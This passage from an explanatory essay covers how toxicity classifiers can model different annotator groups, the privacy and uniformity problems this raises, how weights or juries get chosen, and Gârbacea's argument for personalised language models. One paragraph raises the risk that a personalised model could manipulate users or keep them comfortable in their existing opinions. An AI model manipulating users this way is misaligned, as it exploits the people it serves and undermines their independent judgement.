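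It also performed more evenly across groups than the other models, but still found only 53% of toxic comments for the Asian group, compared with 70% for the Black group. The researchers left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander groups because some combinations of annotator and target had too little data for a model to learn from.

### Privacy, uniform groups and the choice of jury

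Predicting annotators requires information about them, and some of it is dangerous to collect. Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a persecuted group may be unsafe if they identify themselves. Even without names and numbers in the data, anybody who knows a person's survey answers could usually find that person's ratings. The researchers therefore looked for a shorter questionnaire, and found that questions about race, types of social media used, and whether toxic posts are a problem were together as informative as the full set of demographic questions. Gupta and colleagues' model needs only the annotator's group, but that is also sensitive if the group is defined by religion or sexual orientation.

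A model that predicts "the Asian view" may also treat a divided group as uniform. In the data collected by Ali and colleagues, agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha. Gupta and colleagues try to account for disagreement within groups by training on each member's label instead of one label per group, but this raised the averaged F1 score only from 0.64 to 0.65. Fleisig and colleagues also predict how much members of the targeted group will disagree. Their full system predicted this disagreement 28% more accurately than the one that ignored annotators' identities, but it still made large errors.

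Fleisig and colleagues warn that such predictions are no substitute for including minority groups when collecting data. They suggest using the model to find comments on which a community's own judgement would be most useful, and then asking the community. This limits the damage when the model exaggerates or misses a group's view. Munir and colleagues would rely less on demographic categories and ask annotators to describe their experience. That might help find more suitable annotators, but written accounts are harder to turn into quotas or weights and could reveal even more about a person.

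Somebody must also choose the weights or the jury. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use their system to favour groups that already have the most influence. Letting the targeted group decide is also a choice, and it doesn't always settle whose judgement should count. If a comment accuses members of one religion of attacking members of another, both groups could claim to be the target.

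Majority vote also weights the groups. Each annotator gets one vote, so a group's weight depends on how many of its members the company happened to recruit. The advantage of explicit weights is that people can see them, argue about them and check how many decisions would change under different weights. A platform could settle the matter quickly if only 1% of decisions changed, but would need a better justification for its weights if 14% did.

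### A separate answer for each user

Chatbot developers might avoid choosing a jury if each user could have a model that follows their own preferences. Gârbacea (2026) argues for such models in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. She writes that a model trained on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who resembles no real person. Someone with minority preferences on formality, length and level of detail gets answers that match none of the three.

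Pooling can fail people in two ways that Gârbacea doesn't clearly separate. If 60% of users want answers of 100 words and 40% want 500, a model that averages their preferences writes 260 words, which suits nobody, while a model that follows the majority writes 100 words, which suits only the 60%. Training on comparisons often favours the majority in this way, because it can make a model almost certain to give the answer that a moderate majority prefers. Personal models would help in both cases.

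A developer can personalise a model without keeping a complete copy for each person. One way is to put a user's past choices or stated wishes into the text that the model reads before answering. Another is to store a small set of adjustments for each user and apply them to a shared model. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of such adjustments from a single graphics processor. She also reports that personalised models did 15–30% better than others on LaMP, a benchmark of tasks tailored to individual users. This shows that models can adapt to people, but not that adaptation helps people whose values differ from the majority's.

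Gârbacea discusses several objections to personal models. One is that preferences change with mood and context, so a model may treat a temporary preference as permanent. She replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and suggests that a model ask when it's unsure. A more serious objection is that a system that knows what persuades someone can manipulate them, or keep them comfortable with their existing opinions. She acknowledges this risk but argues that a model trained on pooled preferences also influences its users, by pushing them all in the same direction. That is a reason to worry about both kinds of model, but it doesn't show that personal models are safer, particularly since they require much more private information.

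She proposes *bounded personalisation*. Users would choose the style, length and technical level. Personalisation on topics that involve values would need safeguards, such as showing users what the system has learned about them and letting them correct it. Facts, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others would be the same for everyone.

These limits bring back the original problem, because people disagree about what counts as harm and which topics involve values. Gârbacea suggests settling the limits through open deliberation that people can challenge, much as societies make laws despite disagreement. Developers would then have to decide who takes part and how to combine the participants' views.

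Personalisation is most useful when one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else's. A chatbot can offer religious comfort to a grieving user who wants it and practical advice to one who doesn't. But a comment deleted from a forum disappears for everybody. The forum could let each reader choose a filter, but it would still need a common rule for threats and calls to attack someone, since hiding a threat from its target doesn't remove the danger.
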